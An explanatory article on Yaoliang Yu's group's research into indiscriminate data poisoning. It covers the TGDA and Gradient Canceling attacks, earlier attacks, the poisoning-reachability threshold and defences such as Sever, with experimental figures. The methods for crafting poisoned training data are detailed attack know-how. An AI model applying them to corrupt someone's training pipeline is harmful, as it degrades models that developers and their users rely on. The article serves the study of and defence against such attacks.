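# Yaoliang Yu's research on indiscriminate data poisoning

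## The attacker's problem and the attacks that came before

In indiscriminate data poisoning, an attacker adds crafted examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs in general. Researchers also call this an availability attack, because the resulting model no longer does its job well. Around 2022, such attacks were known to work against simple models, but it was much less clear how far they threatened neural networks, which underlie most current AI.

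Yaoliang Yu, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has worked on that question with Gautam Kamath, a colleague in the same department, and Yiwei Lu, then a doctoral student. Yu supervised Lu with Sun Sun of Canada's National Research Council. Kamath had no official supervisory role but sat on Lu's examining committee. Yu, Kamath and Lu wrote the three central papers together. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), which they wrote with Matthew Yang, appeared at the IEEE conference on Secure and Trustworthy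 Machine Learning (SaTML). All three papers became chapters of Lu's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (2025). Lu is now an assistant professor at the University of Ottawa.

### Training and the poisoning ratio

A classifier, such as one that reads handwritten digits, is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as w. The training set is a collection of examples, each an input x with its correct label y. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier fits a set of examples. Training means searching for weights with a low loss on the training set. The usual method uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The developer moves the weights a small step against the gradient, recomputes it and repeats. The weights stop changing once the gradient is zero. The developer then measures accuracy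 on test examples that were not used in training.

Each added example contributes its own gradient to the total, so poisoned examples make training settle on different weights. The attacker never changes the weights directly. Damage counts only if it remains after the developer retrains the model on the clean and poisoned examples together. The accuracy drop is the clean model's test accuracy minus the retrained model's, in percentage points.

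The poisoning ratio, ε_d, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Yu (2024), in the lecture *Data Poisoning*, gives the example of 300 poisoned points beside 10,000 clean ones, a ratio of 3%. The poisoned share of the mixed set is λ = ε_d/(1 + ε_d). The two are nearly equal at small ratios (a ratio of 3% gives a share of 2.9%), but a ratio of 100% means that only half the set is poisoned.

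### Goals, access and knowledge

Two related kinds of attack are better known than indiscriminate attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the retrained model to get one particular test example wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, including Yu, Kamath and Lu, observe in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) that such attacks leave no trace at the level of the whole distribution. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to get any input wrong if it carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker then needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use.

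This division is standard. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), an overview from outside the group, uses the same one. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, also lists targeted and backdoor poisoning separately from plain data poisoning, as tabulated by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) in *Securing AI Systems*. Unlike targeted and backdoor attacks, an indiscriminate attack lowers the accuracy figure that developers monitor. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, most indiscriminate attacks therefore assume that the victim trains or fine-tunes the model, because a ready-made model with poor accuracy would fail the buyer's validation.

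Attackers also differ in what data they can reach. Some can only inject new points, either by sending corrupted samples to a spam filter or chatbot that learns from its users, or by putting them on the web for someone to collect. Others can alter points already in the training set, which normally means breaking into the developer's database. Lu and colleagues study injection because it is more realistic. But an outsider can sometimes change existing points without breaking in. LAION-5B, a large collection for training image generators, stores links instead of pictures. Lu drew eight random samples of 50,000 images each and found that, on average, about a third of the links had expired. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can decide what its links deliver to the next person who downloads the dataset. Lu cites an estimate that 60 US dollars would be enough to poison about 40,000 samples.

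Altering data makes more sense when the person doing it owns the data. To make unlearnable examples, the owner slightly changes every input in a dataset and leaves the labels alone, so that models trained on it learn little of use. The owner then publishes the altered version to keep others from profiting from the data. Critics have said that the technique gives "a false sense of security". Yu places both injection and alteration on one scale, ε_d. At ε_d = 0 there is no poison and training is normal. At ε_d = ∞ no clean data remain, λ is 1, and the problem is that of unlearnable examples. An attacker who can only inject never reaches ε_d = ∞, because the clean points stay in the set however many poisoned points are added.

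As for knowledge, Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Perfect knowledge: the attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure.
- Training-only: the attacker has all of these except the test data.
- Training-data-only: the attacker has the training data and nothing else.

They assume that the attacker knows the training data but not the test data. Test data are often proprietary, so assuming perfect knowledge would be too strong, but existing attacks that use only the training data are weak and often fail against deep networks. The assumption is still generous to the attacker. On a lecture slide, Yu calls full information "not realistic but not a problem for now". The usual defence is that a well-informed attacker represents the worst case. A failed attack is therefore more reassuring than if the attacker had known less, and a successful one is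 less alarming.

### The bilevel problem

Write D_tr for the clean training data, D_p for the poison and D_v for a validation set, clean examples that the attacker holds back to stand in for the unseen test data. The attacker's problem is then:

maximize L(D_v, w*) over the choice of D_p,

where w* minimizes L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w) over w, and |D_p| = ε_d · |D_tr|.

This is a bilevel problem, one optimization inside another. In the inner problem the developer trains a model, and in the outer problem the attacker searches for the poison that makes that model perform as badly as possible on clean data. Lu and colleagues treated the two problems as a game in which the attacker moves first, and based their 2022 attack on that game.

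The trouble is that the poison does not appear in the outer loss at all. It acts only through w*. An attacker who naively asks for the slope of L(D_v, w*) with respect to the poison gets zero. The chain rule gives the true slope as a product:

∂L(D_v, w*)/∂D_p = ∂L(D_v, w*)/∂w* · ∂w*/∂D_p.

The first factor is routine to compute. The second is how the trained model would change if the attacker altered the poison slightly, and in principle each alteration requires training the model again.

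There is a classical way round this. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss is zero. If one poisoned input x_p moves a little, w* has to move just enough to keep that gradient at zero, and differentiating the condition gives

∂w*/∂x_p = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂w∂x_p,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights. With p weights, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, put the cost of computing and inverting H at the order of p³ in time and p² in memory. The small digit-reading network in their own experiments has more than 450,000 weights, so its Hessian would have over 200 billion entries. Numerical shortcuts avoid writing the table out, but the formula still presumes that training has reached its resting point with high precision. Developers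 often stop the training of a neural network well short of that.

In a convex problem, the loss is shaped like a single bowl, so any point where training settles has the lowest possible loss. Support vector machines and logistic regression, two standard linear classifiers, have convex losses, but neural networks do not.

### Attacks before 2022

The crudest attack, label flipping, skips the optimization and simply copies some training examples and gives them wrong labels. In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov described a more refined version for the support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The position of the boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, called support vectors. Their attack flips the labels of examples that are not support vectors, because they are likely to become support vectors once mislabeled.

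The same three then took on the bilevel problem directly in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). Their attack takes an example of one class, flips its label, and moves the input along the gradient that increases the validation loss, using the zero-gradient condition to predict how the classifier will respond. The steps must be tiny because the prediction holds only while the same examples remain support vectors. After each step, the attacker updates the trained solution and computes a new gradient. They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0), with 100 training images and 500 for validation. In the example runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well beyond what flipping the label did alone. Results varied widely over repeated trials, which they attributed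 to the small samples.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached the same derivative from statistics, where an influence function estimates how a fitted model changes when one data point changes. They altered existing training images to change the predictions on chosen test images. Changing two training images per target flipped the prediction on 77% of 591 test images, and changing ten flipped all but one. This targeted attack was on a two-class problem, and it attacked a logistic classifier on top of the frozen layers of a neural network, so the convex theory still applied. Later work used the method for indiscriminate attacks. Other researchers have found influence estimates inaccurate for full neural networks.

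Muñoz-González and colleagues' back-gradient attack trains the model for a fixed number of steps, T, rather than until it converges exactly. It then runs the steps in reverse, recovering the earlier weights one update at a time and adding up how the poisoned input affected each. The computation grows in proportion to T, and the attack doesn't require inverting a Hessian or storing the whole training history. With 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones, the attack raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. On ten-class MNIST, 60 poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones nearly doubled the error of logistic regression.

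The attack was less effective against a convolutional network, the standard design for images. When the authors added ten poisoned images to a training set of 1,000 images of three digits, the network's error rose slightly but not significantly, while the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. They took this as a sign that deep networks may be more resilient, but said the main limitation of their work was the lack of a fuller test. Ten poisoned images are very few, so the experiment provides only limited evidence.

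Another line of work changed the problem into an easier one. The min-max attack of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) replaces the validation loss with the loss on the mixed training set, so that attacker and developer fight over a single number:

max over D_p of min over w of L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w).

With a convex loss, the attacker can swap the two operations and look for the points that the current model fits worst. But the total loss no longer measures what the attacker cares about, because a few points that no model could fit will raise it while the model still handles clean data well.

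Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, fixed this by choosing the bad model first. They obtain its weights, the target parameters, from a label-flip attack with a much larger dose of poison, then look for a small poisoned set D_p that would make training converge to those weights. Their KKT attack (named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum) looks for a D_p such that the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the target sum to zero. This requires neither the Hessian nor repeated retraining, and the 2023 paper from Yu's group starts from the same equation. The KKT attack is a quick grid search for two classes but soon becomes infeasible with more. Koh and colleagues' improved min-max attack keeps the min-max search but admits only points that the target model fits well. Lu and colleagues class these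 attacks as training-only, although the attacker in the 2018 paper also sees the test data. Suya and colleagues (2021) also aim at a target model, but they have no fixed budget and add points until the retrained model is close enough to the target.

Test conditions vary a good deal across these attacks. The table draws mostly on a survey by Lu and colleagues, which covers only image data.

| Attack | Models | Training examples | Poisoning ratio |
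|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip (2011) | Support vector machine | Toy data | 0–40% |
| Biggio and colleagues | Support vector machine | 100 | 0–9% |
| Back-gradient, Muñoz-González and colleagues | Linear classifiers, small networks | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 20% |
| Min-max (2017) | Support vector machine | Up to 60,000 | 0–30% |
| KKT, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang | Support vector machine, logistic regression | 1,800 and 13,007 | 3% |
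| Improved min-max, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang | Support vector machine | 60,000 | 3% |
| Suya and colleagues (2021) | Support vector machine, logistic regression | 1,800 and 13,007 | Not fixed |

Every attack in the table except label flipping produces its poison one point at a time. In the methods that differentiate through training, this was a deliberate choice to save computation. The attacker only has to work out how the trained model responds to changes in one point, and can cycle through the points while holding the others fixed.

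Small training sets made the earlier attacks look easier to compute than they are, and probably made them look stronger too. Lu and colleagues ran the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack on MNIST's 1s and 7s with the poisoning ratio fixed at 3%, and both became less effective as the training set grew. The attacker's work also grows with the training set, since a 3% ratio requires 30 poisoned points for 1,000 images and 1,800 for the full MNIST training set of 60,000.

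## The 2022 attack: poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first

Lu and colleagues modelled poisoning as a Stackelberg game, an idea from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds as well as it can. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned data, x, and the developer follows by choosing the model's weights, w. The developer tries to minimize f, the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together, while the attacker tries to maximize ℓ, the loss on clean validation data. The game is non-zero-sum because the players have different objectives, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

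Written out, this is the same bilevel problem, but treating it as a game raises the question of who moves first. In a zero-sum game with suitably convex losses, the order doesn't affect the outcome, which is why the 2017 min-max attack could swap its two operations. With neural networks, the order can change the outcome. *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Yu co-wrote, names the order of moves as one of the two main difficulties of games with non-convex losses. A poisoner who moves first has to account for how the model will be retrained on the poisoned data.

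### The total gradient

The attacker needs to know how ℓ changes with x when w is free to respond. Combining the chain rule with the zero-gradient condition, as in the 2012 attack on support vector machines, gives the total gradient:

D_x ℓ = ∇_x ℓ − ∇_wx f · (∇²_ww f)⁻¹ · ∇_w ℓ.

The direct effect of the poison on the validation loss, ∇_x ℓ, is zero as before, which leaves

D_x ℓ = −∇_wx f · (∇²_ww f)⁻¹ · ∇_w ℓ.

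This is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇_w ℓ is the direction in which the attacker would like to push the weights.
- (∇²_ww f)⁻¹, the inverse of the training loss's Hessian, accounts for how firmly training holds the weights in place. Weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply and further where it is flat.
- ∇_wx f measures how a change in a poisoned input changes its pull on the weights.

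The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient.

An example with a single weight shows all of this at work. Suppose the clean points all sit at 0, the poisoned points all sit at x, and the model is the mean of the data. With a poisoning ratio of ε, the training loss is f = ½w² + ½ε(w − x)², and it is lowest at w* = εx/(1 + ε). The attacker wants the mean to be far from the clean points, so ℓ = ½w². Since x doesn't appear in ℓ, the plain gradient in x is zero, and an attacker who relied on it would never move the poison. For the total gradient, ∇_w ℓ is w*, the Hessian is 1 + ε and ∇_wx f is −ε, so

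D_x ℓ = εw*/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.03 and x = 10, w* is about 0.29 and the total gradient is about 0.0085. The gradient is positive, so the attacker should move the poison further out.

In the one-weight example, inverting the Hessian means dividing by 1.03. When there are hundreds of thousands of weights, the attacker can avoid the inversion by solving ∇²_ww f · v = ∇_w ℓ for the vector v. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess for v and improves it step by step. Each step requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which standard software can compute without constructing the full Hessian. The time per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

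Lu and colleagues took this way of computing the total gradient from Zhang and colleagues. In Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), the leader climbs along the total gradient while the follower descends along its ordinary gradient. Zhang and colleagues credit the algorithm to Evtushenko (1974) and to Fiez and colleagues (2020). When Zhang and colleagues tested TGDA on image-generating networks, it converged slowly or not at all, and they proposed two faster methods. For poisoning, however, Lu and colleagues report that TGDA seemed the most effective in preliminary experiments, ahead of one of those faster methods.

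TGDA applies the formula at the simulated developer's current weights, even if training has not converged, so for a neural network the result is an approximation. Conjugate gradient also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, which may not be true of a half-trained network. The convergence proofs in Zhang and colleagues apply only near a suitable solution. The evidence that the attack works on neural networks is therefore mainly experimental.

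### Making all the poison at once

Lu and colleagues train a second neural network, the generator, which takes clean training images with their labels and returns altered images. The attacker uses the total gradient to update the generator's weights instead of adjusting poisoned points one at a time. Because all the poisoned images come from the same generator, each update changes all of them, and the changes can work together. The computationally heavy step, solving for v, depends on the developer's model and has to be done only once per update, however many poisoned images there are. Lu and colleagues say that a higher poisoning ratio does not lengthen the attack.

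The generator keeps each image's original label, which makes the attack clean-label. Before the attack, Lu and colleagues train the generator to reproduce clean images, so that the poison starts out looking like ordinary data. Skipping this step made the images visibly different and weakened the attack, reducing the accuracy drop for logistic regression, for example, from 2.79 points to 0.26. The attack sets no hard limit on how far an image may change.

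During the attack, the generator takes one step for every 20 training steps of the simulated developer. When the simulated developer never retrained, the drop was at most 0.05 points on the two models tested. With 20 generator steps for each developer step, the drops were slightly larger than in the main results, at 3.06 points for logistic regression and 1.71 for a three-layer network, but the computation took ten times as long. At the end, Lu and colleagues discard the simulated developer's model and train a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned data.

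### How much damage it did, and how fast

The experiments used the full MNIST collection and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs, also in ten classes. The attacker set aside 30% of the training images for validation. The table gives Lu and colleagues' MNIST results at a poisoning ratio of 3%. Each entry is the accuracy drop in percentage points, followed by the attack's running time in hours. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

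| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

TGDA only ties with the improved min-max attack on logistic regression, but it does better on the neural networks, where the older attacks barely work. The convolutional network had 99.13% accuracy when trained on clean data. The attack lowered that by 1.11 points, which more than doubled the network's mistakes on the 10,000 test images, from 87 to 198.

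CIFAR-10 was easier to poison. TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 69.44% to 65.15%, a drop of 4.29 points, and that of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from 94.95% to 89.41%, a drop of 5.54 points. MetaPoison, a targeted attack that Lu and colleagues adapted for comparison, lowered accuracy by 1.13 and 2.05 points. Running TGDA directly on ResNet-18 required too much computation, so they split the data into eight parts and attacked each on its own graphics processor, which took 162 hours. The ResNet-18 result is the largest drop in the main comparisons, but it may be the hardest to reproduce. The description of the released code, *TGDA Attack*, lists the three MNIST models and the small CIFAR-10 network but not ResNet-18.

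Lu and colleagues write that their attack, TGDA, is "significantly more effective" than earlier ones and "at least an order of magnitude faster". The effectiveness claim holds for neural networks. TGDA was also that much faster than the back-gradient attack, which took 2,153 hours (about three months) on the convolutional network, compared with 75 for TGDA. TGDA was about 17 times faster than improved min-max on logistic regression, but only three to five times faster on the neural networks. Plain min-max was faster than TGDA on all three models, taking 63 hours instead of 75 on the convolutional network, though it did no damage to the neural networks. MetaPoison was also faster on ResNet-18, taking 108 hours compared with 162 for TGDA.

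The comparison also tests two innovations at once, the total gradient and producing the poison in a batch. The min-max and back-gradient attacks make their points one at a time and could not use the generator, so Lu and colleagues ran the original code for those attacks. Their timings therefore do not show how much of the gain comes from each innovation.

### Changing the rules of the game

When Lu and colleagues let the developer move first instead, the drops on MNIST shrank to 2.56 points for logistic regression, 1.06 for the three-layer network and 0.47 for the convolutional network. They conclude that a model is more robust if the developer moves first, even without any specific defence. That is hard to arrange in the situation the attack assumes, where the developer collects data and then trains on it.

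They also tried a zero-sum version, which poses the problem the same way as the min-max attack. It had almost no effect on logistic regression (0.02 points) and slightly improved both networks, consistent with the earlier objection to that approach. But the figures for the two networks are identical to those for the min-max attack in the table, so they may well come from the same runs, in which case they are not separate evidence.

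Another alternative was to aim for the weights of a model already ruined by label flipping, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had done with linear classifiers. But label flipping does little damage to neural networks. Even at a poisoning ratio of 100%, it lowered accuracy by only 0.10 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one, so an attacker would need another way to get target parameters for neural networks.

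### When the attacker doesn't know the model

All these results assume that the attacker knows which model the developer will train. To test the attack without that assumption, Lu and colleagues made poisoned data against one MNIST model and used it on the others. The table entries are accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Poison made against | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
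|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made against either of the simpler models did much less harm to the other two, while poison made against the convolutional network worked on all three. That poison even hurt logistic regression more than the poison designed for logistic regression did, so TGDA had not found the most damaging poison for the simplest model, where the optimization should be easiest. A better attack could therefore cause larger drops in accuracy than TGDA did.

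### Defences, and Kamath's part in one of them

Lu and colleagues tested four defences on MNIST. Three of them remove the 3% of training points that look most suspicious. Since the poison made up 2.9% of the mixed set, a perfect detector could have removed all of it.

The most effective defense was *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), which Kamath had helped design as a graduate student at MIT. It starts from the observation that a small group of bad points can shift a model only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. The developer trains the model as usual, computes the gradient of each training point at the final weights, and subtracts the average gradient from each. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction along which these gradients vary most. Each point's outlier score is the square of its gradient's component in that direction.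 The developer removes the points with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats until the remaining scores are low enough.

Suppose an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the data and the gradients of the good points have variance at most σ² in every direction. Then, under some further conditions, Sever very probably finds weights at which the gradient of the true loss is small, on the order of σ√ε plus whatever error ordinary training leaves. Unlike the bounds for most simple methods, this one does not get worse as the number of weights grows. For convex losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that the resulting model is nearly the best possible. For neural networks, they guarantee only a point where training would nearly settle, which may still be a poor model.

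In the Sever paper's own experiments, the defence did well on linear models. With 1% of the data corrupted, a spam filter trained with Sever had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for other defences and 3% on clean data. On a drug-design task with 10% corruption, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51–2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data.

Against TGDA, Sever helped much less. The table shows the accuracy drops that remained after each defence, as Lu and colleagues report them.

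| Defence | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Remove points with the highest loss | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Remove points with the highest influence | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Sever | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| MaxUp | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

MaxUp keeps all the training data, makes several randomly altered copies of each image, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Lu and colleagues suggest that it fails partly because the attacker has already planned for retraining.

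Sever, the best defence they tried, removed about a quarter of the damage to logistic regression and about an eighth of the damage to each network. Their description of Sever as significantly reducing the attack's effectiveness, and as potentially a good defence, is stronger than these figures support. A developer would also struggle to spot the poisoned images made against the networks, which look much like clean ones, though those made against logistic regression are easy to tell apart.

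### Why the drops stayed small

All three drops in accuracy on MNIST are smaller than the poisoning ratio of 3%. Lu and colleagues count this as a limitation because they want a given share of poison to reduce accuracy by far more than that, as seems possible in simpler settings. In his thesis, Lu calls the networks "surprisingly robust" and says the loss of accuracy was consistently below the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, however, both drops at a ratio of 3% were larger than 3 points. His description does fit the results at high ratios, where adding more poison increased the drop only modestly and the drop stayed well below the ratio.

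A separate experiment on unlearnable examples shows how much clean data can protect a model. Lu and colleagues used a zero-sum version of TGDA to alter a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained ResNet-18 on the result. Accuracy was 91.85% with 60% of the set altered and 85.77% with 80% altered. It fell to 16.65% when the whole set was altered, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

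According to Lu, results like these fit the common view around 2022 that indiscriminate poisoning was essentially harmless to deep networks. Lu thought that conclusion was premature, since the drops could be small either because the problem was hard or because the optimization algorithm was weak. The group's 2023 attack, Gradient Canceling, produced larger drops, which suggests that the algorithm was at least part of the reason.

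## The 2023 limits: how much poison a target model requires

An attacker who could edit a trained model's weights, which is called parameter corruption, would not need to poison its data. GradPC, published by Sun, Zhang and colleagues in 2020, uses the gradient to find the weights with the lowest accuracy within a set distance of the trained ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) used GradPC as a benchmark for poisoning in their second paper, first released as *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The table gives accuracy drops on MNIST in percentage points, followed by the relative change in the weights.

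| Model | TGDA, 3% poison | GradPC, smaller change | GradPC, larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 (2.45) | 22.55 (0.5) | 70.87 (1) |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 (0.55) | 20.03 (0.5) | 66.90 (1) |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 (0.74) | 24.78 (0.5) | 86.15 (1) |

TGDA moved the three-layer network's weights slightly further than the weaker version of GradPC did, but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 20. Much less accurate models therefore exist close to the clean one, and TGDA did not reach them. Either its search was too weak, or no poisoned dataset of that size leads to those models.

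### Which models can poisoned data produce?

Suppose the attacker has chosen target parameters w. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the loss at w over the clean data, μ, and g(ν) the average over the poison, ν. Training can settle at w only if the gradient over the mixed set is zero:

(1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν) = 0,

where λ is the poisoned share. Lu and colleagues call w reachable if some permitted set of poison satisfies this equation. Dividing by 1 − λ gives g(μ) + ε_d g(ν) = 0, so the poison's average gradient must point the opposite way from the clean one and be 1/ε_d times as large. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, that is about 33 times as large.

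Whether the attacker can do this depends on the loss. In least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, the gradient of one example is (wᵀx − y)x. An attacker who chooses x and y freely can make this gradient as large as necessary in any direction, so any ratio above zero is enough. Statisticians already knew that a single bad point can move such a fit without limit. Lu and colleagues show that the attacker can also choose where the fit ends up. In their test on a small regression problem, the attack reached its target at every ratio, but smaller amounts of poison had to lie further from the clean data.

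Logistic regression is different. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, multiply each input by its label to get x̃, and let t = wᵀx̃, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The gradient of one example is −x̃/(1 + eᵗ), and its inner product with w is −t/(1 + eᵗ). A bad model gets many clean examples wrong, which typically makes the inner product ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ positive, meaning that training on clean data would shrink w. The poison has to pull the other way. But t/(1 + eᵗ) is never more than about 0.28, a value it reaches near t = 1.28. Moving a poisoned point further out doesn't help, because the model then fits it so confidently that its gradient fades almost to nothing. With each poisoned point pulling back by at most 0.28, the required ratio is at least

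τ = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.28.

If the inner product is 0.1, for example, τ is about 0.36, so the attacker would need about 3,600 poisoned examples for every 10,000 clean ones, or 26% of the mixed set. If the inner product is zero or negative, any ratio is enough. Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data and no training.

For two-class logistic regression, a ratio of τ is also sufficient if the poisoned inputs can be any size. The attacker places every poisoned point at the same suitable multiple of g(μ), which makes its gradient point exactly opposite to the clean gradient. If the inputs must stay within some range, τ is still a lower bound, but the attacker may need a higher ratio.

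### Gradient Canceling

The attack, Gradient Canceling (GC), turns the reachability equation into a quantity to minimize:

½ ‖g(μ) + ε_d g(ν)‖².

The attacker computes g(μ) once, at the target, and takes a random sample of clean examples as the initial poison. At each step, the attacker computes the poison's gradient, adds it to the clean one, and shifts every poisoned input to make the sum smaller, leaving the labels unchanged. Because the target is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to simulate the developer's training or solve for the inverse Hessian, unlike in TGDA. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's KKT attack started from the same equation, but GC replaces their grid search with gradient descent, so it also works with many classes and neural networks.

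The table shows the accuracy drops after retraining at a ratio of 3%. Gradient matching is a targeted attack that Lu and colleagues adapted. It aligns the direction of the poison's gradient with the gradient of a loss that rewards mistakes, without aiming at particular weights. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images.

| Data and model | Drop at the target itself | τ | GC | TGDA | Gradient matching |
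|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

GC reduced accuracy more than either of the other attacks on every model. Every drop in accuracy was larger than the poisoning ratio, a result TGDA had not achieved on MNIST.

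Much of the improvement seems to come from GradPC's targets, which are far worse models than the ones TGDA produces. When Lu and colleagues gave GC targets taken from TGDA's poisoned models, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 2.66 points for logistic regression, 1.39 for the three-layer network and 0.98 for the convolutional network, slightly less than TGDA did.

### What the threshold limits

In two-class logistic regression, where the theory is complete, τ is a good predictor of how much poison a target requires. Lu and colleagues used label flipping on MNIST's 1s and 7s to make three targets with test errors of 5%, 10% and 15%, for which τ was 0.070, 0.171 and 0.312. The 2021 attack by Suya and colleagues stopped at ratios of 0.058, 0.162 and 0.300, slightly below τ, as expected of an attack that stops just short of the target.

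τ limits how closely an attacker can reproduce one set of weights, but an attack that cancels only part of the clean gradient can still push training to some other bad model. ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points at a ratio of 0.03, though τ for its target was 1.29. The convolutional network on MNIST, whose target had a τ of 0.98, lost 20.10 points at a ratio of 0.1, most of the 24.78 it would have lost with the target weights. Lu and colleagues recommend computing τ first and discarding any target whose τ exceeds the available ratio. By that rule, an attacker limited to a ratio of 0.03 would have discarded all five targets in the table.

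The threshold τ also depends on the scale of the target's weights. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier lowers τ, even though it leaves the predictions unchanged and only makes the classifier less confident. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, with three training points, clean training gives weights w*, so reaching w* takes no poison. Reaching 2w*, which classifies every point the same way, would take a ratio of 0.67. On MNIST, halving the logistic regression target's weights reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the accuracy drop at a ratio of 3% from 22.97 points to 44.11.

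τ approaches zero as the weights do. In theory, then, an attacker could ruin a linear classifier with even a tiny amount of poison, if the poisoned inputs could be arbitrarily large. Halving the target also shows that retraining can produce a model other than the target. At a ratio of 1, the attack on the halved target lowered accuracy by 79.55 points, while the target itself would have lowered it by only 70.87.

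With more than two classes, the 0.28 in the formula becomes larger, about 1.1 for ten classes, which lowers the proven threshold. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class τ for all their models because they found it "much more indicative". This two-class value is about four times the proven one on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 times on TinyImageNet, so the proven threshold for ResNet-18 is about 0.33 instead of 1.29.

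One of their own experiments shows that the two-class figure can't be a true limit in these cases. At a ratio of 1, TGDA had produced a ten-class logistic regression model whose τ is 2.33 by the two-class formula. Assuming training had converged, TGDA reached a model that the formula rules out at that ratio. The ten-class formula gives a τ of about 0.59, which is consistent with this result.

The guarantee is even weaker for neural networks. Because the derivation uses only the last layer's gradient, a target is unreachable if its ratio is below the proven threshold, but may also be unreachable above it. Even if the gradient is zero across the whole network, retraining may not end at the target. A non-convex loss has many points with zero gradient, some of which training would leave after a tiny disturbance, and the developer's training starts from new random weights, so it may end at a different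 point.

The first version of the paper claimed more than this. Its abstract said that poisoning attacks "become effective only when the poisoning ratio exceeds our threshold", but its own results at 3% contradict that. The more careful published version replaces the term "model poisonability" with "model poisoning reachability", adds "Model-Targeted" to the title, and lists the focus on specific target parameters as a limitation. Lu and colleagues thank the reviewers for improving the paper's precision.

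A limit on damage would have to cover every bad model at once, and other researchers have approached that problem in several ways. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that, for some learning problems, a poisoning ratio of ε is enough to stop any learner from guaranteeing an error below ε. In their lethal dose conjecture, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, even the best possible defence can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Suya and colleagues (2023) found that, for linear models, data resist poisoning most when the classes are far apart and vary little, and when the poisoned points have to stay within a small region.

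### Clipping and defences

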